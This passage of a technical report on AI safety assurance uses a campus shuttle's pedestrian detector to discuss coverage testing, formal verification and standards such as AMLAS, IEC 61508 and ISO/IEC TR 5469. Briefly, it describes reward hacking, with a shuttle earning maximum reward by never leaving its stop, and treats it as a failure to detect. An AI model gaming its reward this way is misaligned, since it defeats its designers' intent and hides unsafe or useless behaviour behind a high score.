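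The table cannot reveal a rule that never applies. Suppose a fifth rule sounds the horn if a person has been out of sight for more than a second. The shuttle drops lost tracks after half a second, so this rule can never apply. It does no harm, but it shows that someone on the team believes the shuttle keeps hidden people in memory for longer than it does.

Larger rule sets need a different method because 20 yes-or-no conditions make 1,048,576 rows. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can look for an input that meets no rule's conditions, or one that meets the conditions of two rules with incompatible actions. If it shows that no such input exists, the rules have no gap or conflict of that kind. However, the proof covers only labels and distances inside the software. If the detector labels a crouching child "unidentified", the shuttle may still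 steer around the child at walking pace, even with rules that cover every combination.

### Testing combinations of conditions

A similar table for the shuttle's operating conditions would be far too large to test. Suppose engineers describe the ODD with ten factors, such as weather, light, road surface and clothing, and give each factor four values. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Combination testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the list has

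45 × 16 = 720 items

Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of values. At least 16 tests are needed, and in practice a few dozen are enough, because a program can choose tests that repeat as few pairs as possible.

This works well if most faults appear when one or two factors have particular values. There is little reason to assume this of a trained model, because its output can depend on many features of an image together. The shuttle's detector might fail only when the sun is low, the road is wet enough to reflect it and the pedestrian wears pale clothes.

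| Sun | Road | Clothes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wet | Dark | Detected |
| Low | Dry | Pale | Detected |
| High | Wet | Pale | Detected |
| Low | Wet | Pale | Missed |

The first three tests cover every pair of values in the dangerous combination, so a team could complete its list of 720 pairs without running the fourth. Missing a combination of three values this way would be common. Ten factors with four values each have 7,680 such combinations, and each test covers 120 of them, so thirty tests can cover at most 3,600, or 47 percent. Covering all of them takes at least 64 tests. A team that can't run enough tests to do this for every factor can do it for the few that affect visibility, where it has a physical reason to expect trouble.

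Combination tests deliberately give fog at dusk as much weight as sunshine at noon, however often each occurs, so the share of tests that the shuttle passes is not an estimate of its failure rate. This weighting is consistent with Adelard's guidance that test data should represent the items of concern and may contain them in different proportions from the training data. A single pass is also weak evidence about a pair of values, just as a single run is weak evidence about a scenario whose results vary.

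Engineers write the list of factors and can leave some out. Hoss and colleagues recommend that engineers use triggering events, such as poor weather and poor reflections, as test scenarios once they have identified them. They also report that perception testing remains incomplete in general because there is no complete specification. Covering all 720 pairs from the engineers' list therefore does not fully test the detector.

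### Estimating how often something new will appear

Combination testing cannot help with a factor that nobody listed, such as artificial smoke from a student film. But the shuttle's logs can show how often new things still turn up. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 encounters into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the left", and find that 40 types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log:

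P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

Here N₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of encounters. This works because we can remove any one encounter from the log and treat it as the next one. Its type is new compared with the other 9,999 encounters only if it occurs nowhere else in the log, which is true of exactly 40 of the 10,000.

The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) / N, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 15, the error is 0.08 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 0.3 or 0.5 percent.

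The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix of situations as the log. Encounters may not be independent during a graduation ceremony, which can produce dozens of related ones in one afternoon. The mix of situations changes if the team records its log in the summer holiday and uses the estimate in term time.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types. If "person with an animal" is one type, someone with a horse is not a new type once the shuttle has met someone with a dog. But if every breed of dog is a separate type, new types will keep appearing for years. The engineers should define the types before counting, and put two encounters in the same type only if the shuttle needs to handle them in the same way.

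Even a correct estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type does not show how quickly that chance will fall. For example, suppose most encounters on two campuses are of common types, but the first campus also has 109 rare types, each with a chance of one in 10,000 per encounter, and the second has 4,000 rarer types, each with a chance of one in a million. After 10,000 encounters, each log should contain about 40 types seen once, which gives an estimate of about 0.4 percent for both campuses. After another 10,000, the chance of a new type falls to about 0.15 percent on the first campus but only to 0.39 percent on the second. Even if the second team made the shuttle handle all 40 types it had seen once perfectly, about 99 percent of the rare encounters would still be of other types.

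At 500 encounters a day, a rate of 0.4 percent means two new types a day. Most may be harmless, since the shuttle can often respond correctly to a type it has never encountered, but the estimate doesn't distinguish harmless types from dangerous ones. If the rate hardly falls as the log grows, the developer should stop trying to complete the list and concentrate on a safe response to anything unfamiliar.

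### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Engineers can also look for untested behaviour inside the detector. *DeepXplore* counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold in some test / all neurons

The idea of measuring coverage comes from conventional testing, where a line of code that no test executes may contain an undiscovered fault. One later measure divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts those that the tests reach. Others count combinations of neurons within a layer or across layers.

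The analogy with code is weak because an engineer can read an unexecuted line and work out which input would reach it, whereas an inactive neuron usually has no meaning that anyone can state. Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7 percent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 percent in another. If the shuttle's team retrains its detector, coverage may change even if the tests stay the same.

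Early experiments seemed to show that tests with high neuron coverage found more faults. Many of these tests came from programs that searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that this search probably found the faults regardless of coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment and found that coverage was a less effective guide than the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output.

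Ordinary mistakes matter more for the shuttle than deliberate attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of unaltered images a network misclassified, but did find one when the tests included adversarial examples. *NPC* (2022), however, reports that adding more misclassified natural images to a set of tests increased neuron coverage.

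An increase of this kind could come from adding new images, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested for this by comparing the coverage added by inputs that caused errors with the coverage added by inputs with harmless noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the noisy ones. The models processed language rather than images, so the result may not apply exactly to a pedestrian detector, but it makes the increase in *NPC* much less convincing as evidence that coverage tracks faults.

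Ren and colleagues found that coverage correctly reflected the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs represented different categories in 30. A team could therefore use coverage to notice that 5,000 new test images are nearly the same as the old ones, though comparing the images directly may take less work.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has also questioned what the newer measures are meant to count. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the idea that neuron states which are rare on familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. This is more specific than the original hope that activating more neurons would reveal more faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC, a leading measure from 2023, can fall when a team adds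 tests. NLC uses the spread of neurons' outputs and the correlations between them instead of a threshold. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Under the original proposal for NLC, any test that lowers the value is ignored, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the team gets 62.5 if it runs the tests with smaller outputs first and 100 if it runs them last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a share of a total and doesn't show when to stop testing.

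It may be better to combine internal measures with measures that do not depend on the network, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, in which a separate model reduces each image to a few features and engineers apply combination testing to those features. The method correlated strongly with fault detection, but the separate model also learns from data, so it may have no feature for something missing from its training images.

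### Proving a property for every input in a region

Tests examine individual inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a stated region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X is the region of inputs and ψ is the required property of the output. A verification program either proves the claim, finds a counterexample or gives up.

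One of their examples shows how such a proof works. A tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. It calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose engineers want to prove that z never exceeds 3. The simplest method calculates a range for each step. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z must lie between −4 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method does not account for the fact that y₁ and y₂ cannot both be 2.

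The program can then split the region at x₂ = 0. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1, so z is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at most 2, so z is again at most 3. The two halves cover the whole region, so the program has proved the claim without testing any inputs.

Real networks also contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A program may have to consider both cases for many of these units, and the number of combinations can double with each one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that all known methods that always give an answer take exponential time in the worst case. Methods that calculate tighter ranges have to consider both cases for fewer units.

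The best-known example is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left. One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

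In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The programs proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, did on these and some larger networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Region for each query | Result |
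|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of one image | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Much smaller than the original | Small changes to one image | 66 proved, of 72 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 of full brightness to one image | 123 proved, of 200 |
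| Traffic-sign classifiers | About 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one image | None proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |

The National Academies committee's judgement that these methods do not scale to large networks now needs a qualification, because the program proved every property in the set for VGG-16, a large network. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters but were harder to verify, partly because they use more complicated calculations and partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer queries, had removed the images that were easy to verify. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result needs confirmation, because ACT gave ten incorrect or incomplete results elsewhere, and the transformer set contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

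Such methods are still far from handling language models if the region is all possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A proof is feasible only for a set of texts whose structure the program can use.

The size of the region a proof covers matters more to a safety case than the size of the network. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so a region can cover a meaningful part of the operating conditions, such as every approach from straight ahead within stated speeds. A region around one photograph covers only slight changes to that photograph. One set of queries in the competition concerned camera movements, but these were typically only a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Even with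 proofs for a million photographs, the image of the next pedestrian the shuttle meets would almost certainly lie outside all of the regions.

Verification programs can also contain faults. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so only once. Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote the second-placed program, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool, and it made no such errors. Many programs assume exact arithmetic, while the network in the vehicle rounds its results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in operation. A developer can reduce both risks by checking important results with a second program and requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

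### What each measure lets a safety case claim

The shuttle's developer could use these measures to support the following claims, provided the safety case includes the lists and regions behind them.

| Measure | Claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-set check | For every combination of the listed conditions, the rules give exactly one action | Whether the detector reports the conditions correctly and whether the action is safe |
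| Combination tests | The shuttle has passed a test with every possible pair of the listed values | Hazards that need three or more factors, and the failure rate |
| Good–Turing estimate | About 0.4 percent of encounters will be of types not yet in the log, if conditions stay the same | Which new types are dangerous |
| Neuron coverage | The tests produced varied activity inside the detector | How many pedestrians the detector misses |
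| Formal verification | No input in the stated region violates the stated property | Inputs outside the region |

None of these claims replaces the 30,000 failure-free demands needed to support a failure probability below 0.0001, because none is about how often the shuttle fails. The rule-set check should come first, since it takes little effort and can give a complete answer. Formal verification is worth the effort for any small network with physical inputs, such as one that chooses a braking force from speed and distance, but it adds little to the case for the pedestrian detector. If time is limited, a team can most safely leave out neuron coverage.

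## Best practice for each AI technique and what following it shows

Two teams can run the same tests, with the same coverage, on detectors they built with very different levels of care. An assessor will therefore also ask how each team built and checked its component, and compare the answer with technique-specific best practice, the methods experts expect for a given kind of AI.

Best practice for an AI technique is narrower than general software practice. Reviewing every code change, for example, is general practice because it helps with the shuttle's door controls as much as with its pedestrian detector. Following best practice for a technique is also different from achieving a good safety result. If the shuttle's team keeps its test images strictly apart from its training images, the measured miss rate is more credible, but it could still be as bad as one pedestrian in 50.

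### Typical errors of each technique

| Technique | Characteristic error | Practice that addresses it | Evidence for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Test data leak into training, so the score is too high | Separate people collect and hold the final test data | Origin of every recording, a search for duplicates, results on the unseen data |
| Reinforcement learning | The component earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour | Tests that measure safety directly instead of the reward | The reward formula and its history, results in difficult scenarios, logs of whole runs |
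| Hand-written rules | Gaps, conflicts and rules whose reason nobody recorded | A check of all combinations, and a written reason for each rule | The solver's report, the list of reasons, tests at each threshold |
| Evolutionary or random search | A lucky run passes for a typical one | Many seeds, a fixed time limit and a final test on new scenarios | Results for every seed, including the bad ones |
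| Language models | A fluent answer contains a false statement | New test questions, repeated runs and a check of answers against their source | Prompts, model version, settings and every graded answer |

Leakage can occur even if nobody copies a test image into the training data. Suppose the shuttle's camera records a person crossing the road in 300 successive images, and a program randomly assigns 80 percent of all images to training and the rest to testing. For 96 percent of the test images, the image just before or just after will be in the training data. That image shows the same person in the same coat at almost the same spot, so the test partly measures memorisation. The team should assign each recording entirely to training or entirely to testing, and preferably do the same with whole days or places.

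In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose actions that increase its total reward. If the reward depends only on keeping a distance from pedestrians, a shuttle can get the maximum by never leaving its stop. Engineers call this reward hacking. They cannot detect it from the reward alone, because the unwanted behaviour produces the high score.

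Evolutionary search makes random changes to a design, keeps the versions with the best scores and repeats the process. A team might use it to tune the shuttle's braking thresholds in simulation. If one run in ten produces thresholds that look excellent only by luck, a team that makes 20 runs has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one such result. Testing the best thresholds on scenarios not used in the search removes any advantage they gained by luck.

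A language model that summarises fault reports for the shuttle's mechanics might include a brake inspection that the report doesn't mention. A good score on a public set of questions is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, since the questions may have been in its training data and the provider may not reveal what those data contained. The shuttle's operator would get better evidence by writing new questions from its own fault reports and repeating the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

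### AMLAS, a method for supervised learning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that divides the work on a supervised model into six stages. Each stage produces one part of the safety case from a template. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a car that has to recognise stop signs.

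1. **Scope.** The team states what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, without mentioning machine learning. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the images in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these limits into measures that suit a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed ones, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The model must reach this score throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.
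3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, then produces separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds artificial images because it has too few of heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reason for each decision and choose a model with the help of the internal test data.
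5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces data that the developers have not used. These should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. In the example, the team increases the fog until the model no longer meets its requirement, then compares that level with the fog expected in operation.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model on the vehicle's own computer and plans how to monitor it. The car in the example stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, which may reduce accuracy, so the team repeats the verification there.

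When a check fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. For example, if the component performs poorly in fog, the team may need new data or a different requirement.

The stop-sign example also shows how much the method relies on its users' judgement. At ten images a second, a false-detection rate of 1 percent would produce six false detections a minute, which is tolerable only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes. A combined score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds signs in 95 percent of images, because good results on one part of the score can offset bad results on another. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that the detector still meets the three original limits.

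The requirement for complete data is also demanding. The six conditions in stage 2 have three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the example requires images of every combination that can occur. The requirement for balanced data is easy to meet without collecting more images. The team has too few images of several signs that warn of wild animals, so it merges them into one class. This is harmless if the car reacts to all of these signs in the same way, but it would hide a shortage of data if the car had to tell them apart.

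Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, emergency braking for pedestrians and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues describe its use with a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, its users identified a hazard that the original analysis missed, in which the software correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the tissue. These cases show that people outside the original team can use the method and that it can accommodate new hazards. None of them includes a comparison of failure rates between components built with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to choose precise measures for safety and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

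### AMLAS-RL and the missing data set

AMLAS assumes that a team can collect its data before training. In reinforcement learning, the component generates data as it acts, so a change in its behaviour changes the data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in stage 3, where a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets. The four data properties apply largely to the simulator and the way the component explores it. For example, accuracy requires the simulated vehicle to move as the real one does.

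The requirements in stage 2 concern sequences of actions, because a single turn of the wheel is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. In stage 4, developers record the reward formula and any separate penalty for unsafe behaviour. In stage 6, they log the sequence of states before a failure, which can help reveal reward hacking. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they work.

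Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

| Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 random trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
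| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in 1,500 random trials but failed two of the requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3. The independent plan was useful here because it was designed to find difficult situations, whereas more random trials would mostly have repeated easy ones.

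However, the results support weaker conclusions than the table suggests. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of the success rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 60.2 percent does not show that the true rate is at least 60 percent. The shortfall near the obstacle is six missions out of 250, which could also be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the tests report an average, while the limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission. With an average of 15.9, many missions could still spend far more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.

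The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The formulas printed in the paper swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably only a printing error, because the reported results make sense, but it shows why someone should review the formal requirements as well as the model.

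### How IEC 61508 grades techniques

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, prescribes stricter techniques for more dangerous functions, which neither York method does. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it has to remove. Each level permits about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below.

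Engineers can calculate whether a design meets its SIL only for random hardware failures. For software, the standard therefore lists development techniques and grades each one, for each SIL, as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A team may omit a highly recommended technique but must record its reasons, as Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains for the hardware part of the standard.

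One entry in the 2010 edition's table for software design concerns AI, and its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The grade is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that the entry concerns AI that changes a control system in response to a fault, and *AI at work* (2021) also describes it as covering error correction. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) instead treats the grade as a judgement on AI in general, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and compare with its requirements.

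The narrower interpretation fits the text better. A companion entry in the standard even describes AI favourably for this purpose, because engineers might derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That describes an expert system rather than a neural network, so the entry was probably not meant to decide whether a car may use a trained pedestrian detector.

This does not make the shuttle's detector acceptable under the standard, because the other entries still apply. One requires links between each safety requirement and the software, which a trained model cannot provide in the usual form. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that choosing measures by SIL can hardly work for machine learning, and proposes a separate argument for each system, much as UL 4600 requires. This is convincing for now,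 because a committee would need to know how much "split the data by recording" reduces dangerous failures to grade it for SIL 2, and nobody has the decades of experience that support the grades for ordinary code.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is meant to connect AI to IEC 61508, but it does not grade individual AI techniques. This technical report was published in January 2024 and contains guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report first classifies AI by its role, using six usage levels.

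| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | The pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that warns technicians about a worn brake sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that proposes braking rules |
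| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to write the sensor-warning software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids crowds, so the backup has to act less often |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | Passenger announcements |

The technology class depends on whether engineers have suitable methods for the AI. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing safety standards. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary safety. In class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods, so the report offers no way to achieve the necessary safety at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because isolation keeps the AI from affecting safety.

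One component can contain elements of several classes. The software library that does a trained network's arithmetic can belong to class I, while the network itself belongs to class II or III. The shuttle's braking rules could be class I, since engineers can read and review them. The detector's class is debatable, because it depends on whether the team's extra methods are good enough. The safety case has to establish whether they are, so a class II label is a result of the assessment and cannot be used as evidence for it.

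An annex goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 one by one. Many, such as codes that detect corrupted data, apply to AI unchanged. Others need a new interpretation. "Graceful degradation", for example, can mean that the system restricts what it does when the model becomes less certain. The annex calls software without memory "not appropriate" for AI. This is too sweeping, because a frozen detector that treats each image separately has no memory of earlier ones.

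Ladkin objects that the report's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself during operation. He quotes a passage that divides an AI system into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library and contains little knowledge of the system's purpose.

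His counterexample is an experimental NASA fighter aircraft. Its neural network altered the commands to the control surfaces, partly so that the pilot could keep flying after some of those surfaces had failed. The network was the controller's AI component, and it produced commands rather than predictions. Treating it like a library would overlook one of the main influences on the aircraft's safety.

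The published text differs from the passage Ladkin quotes. It divides AI into a model and its parameters, which fits a neural controller better, because the network's structure is the model and its trained numbers are the parameters. But his conclusion that the report does not cover adaptive control still holds for a controller that learns in flight, because at levels A1 to C the classification permits learning only during development, and an aircraft's controller cannot be at level D.

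The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. It will cover class I directly and class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page about the draft of Part 1 from BSI, the British standards body. The draft scope of Part 3, also on BSI's website, mentions classes II and III in an incomplete sentence, so it does not make clear how the software rules treat class III.

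TS 22440 is to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used in development. Companies will have to use TS 22440 alongside existing safety standards, so it will not replace the SILs.

### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

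Carmakers already have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends two older standards, ISO 26262 on faults in vehicle electronics and ISO 21448 on functional insufficiencies. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle and analyse how wrong outputs could cause harm. They then build a safety argument and monitor the component after release. This process is close to AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues list among the influences on the specification.

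Aviation is developing both regulations and an engineering standard for AI. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI, mainly for models that assist people or share tasks with them. It covers model assurance, how people work with the model, and ethical questions. The planned standard ED-324, which the American organisation SAE will publish as ARP6983, describes the engineering process in more detail. It adds work on data and training to aviation's existing processes. It concentrates on supervised models that developers freeze before use, so a controller that learns in flight would need other guidance.

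In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine-learning practice for medical devices, based on a list that American, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. The principles do not specify how well a device must perform. One requires test data to be independent of training data, so scans of the same patient should not be split between the two sets. Developers should also consider whether scans in the two sets come from the same hospital or machine. Another principle focuses on how well the doctor and the software perform together, since an accurate program can still do harm if doctors misread its output.

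| Document | Field | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, third edition | Industry in general | Reached the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Industry in general | Guidance, published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Industry in general | In draft; comments on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposal; consultation ended in February 2026 |
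| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| Good machine-learning practice | Medical devices | Principles, published January 2025 |

The date for IEC 61508-3 comes from IEC's project entry, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The date for TS 22440 comes from the entry for Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain examples. A developer who wants to claim compliance today can use a published specification for cars, but the most relevant requirements for aircraft and general industry are still drafts.

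### Does following good practice lower the risk?

Companies often argue that a component built with good practice is safer, because good practice prevents faults and fewer faults mean fewer dangerous failures. Long experience supports this argument for conventional software. Engineers can trace a failure to a line of code, work out which review or test should have caught the mistake, and improve their practice.

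Adelard objects that engineers cannot trace and remove faults in a trained model as they can in code, which makes it hard to learn which practices work. It adds that AI practice dates quickly, so recommended practices may change before anyone has enough experience to judge them. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, similarly reports that AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice.

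The objection is weaker for faults in the process that produced the model. Engineers can find a duplicated recording, a wrong label or a group of pedestrians missing from the data even though they cannot interpret the model's parameters. TR 5469 suggests examining the training process with failure modes and effects analysis, a conventional method in which engineers ask how each step could go wrong and work out the consequences. Keeping test data separate is also unlikely to become outdated, because the reason for it does not depend on the type of model.

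But preventing an error in a test is different from preventing one in the product. Suppose leakage makes the shuttle's detector appear to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 when it really misses one in 50. Correcting the test doesn't change the detector, so the risk falls only if the developer responds to the new figure, for example by delaying the launch or lowering the speed limit. Adding missing images of wheelchair users to the training data, by contrast, can improve the detector. A safety case should make clear which practices changed the component and which only improved the team's knowledge of it.

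Leakage is common enough to justify the precaution. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), collects reports of it from 17 scientific fields, affecting nearly 300 papers. These are cases that reviewers had already found, so the total does not give a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed clearly better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared.

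Sometimes a correction changes much less. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler (2020) searched two popular image collections and found that about 3 percent of the test images in one and 10 percent in the other had near-copies in the training data. Replacing those images raised the models' error rates by roughly a tenth, but hardly changed which models did best. The increase matters little to a researcher who only wants to choose the better model, but if a developer claims a failure probability just below a limit, an increase of a tenth might put the true figure above it. Both studies concern published research, so they do not show how often companies make the same mistake in safety-critical products.

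Britain's nuclear regulator expects more than good practice for software that matters to safety. It expects evidence of "production excellence", which means that the developer followed suitable standards, managed quality and tested thoroughly. It also expects independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished product. If the evidence of production excellence has weaknesses, the developer must do additional work to compensate for them.

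This approach answers much of Adelard's objection, because the independent checks do not depend on the recommended practices working. The verification team in the AMLAS-RL example had the same role when it tested the vehicle near the obstacle. For the shuttle, a separate team could collect its own recordings on the campus and run them through the exact version that will go into service. But if both teams consider only people who are standing or walking, neither will notice that the detector misses someone who has fallen.

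The safety case should therefore link each practice to the particular error it guards against. For example, it could include the claim that leakage between recordings does not explain the detector's low miss rate, because the verification recordings come from days and places that the developers never used. An assessor can check this claim against the data log. It would be much too strong to claim that the detector is safe just because the team followed AMLAS.

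## Finding the hazards an AI component can cause

A detector built with every recommended practice will still produce wrong outputs, and the developer needs to know which of them can hurt someone. The effect of a wrong output depends on the rest of the vehicle and on the surroundings, so the output is not a hazard by itself. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) give the example of a car that misses a speed-limit sign. The same mistake is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one.

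### From a weakness in the detector to an injury

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, describes how such a mistake can lead to harm. It covers dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has broken, while hardware faults and programming errors fall under ISO 26262. The table applies ISO 21448's chain of causes to the shuttle.

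| Link in the chain | Meaning | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A shortfall in specification or performance | The detector learned from few images of people carrying large objects |
| Triggering condition | A circumstance that activates the shortfall | A student crosses the road behind a large cardboard box |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one component | The detector reports nobody |
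| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle does wrong | The shuttle does not brake |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm that results | The shuttle is moving unbraked towards a place where someone may be |
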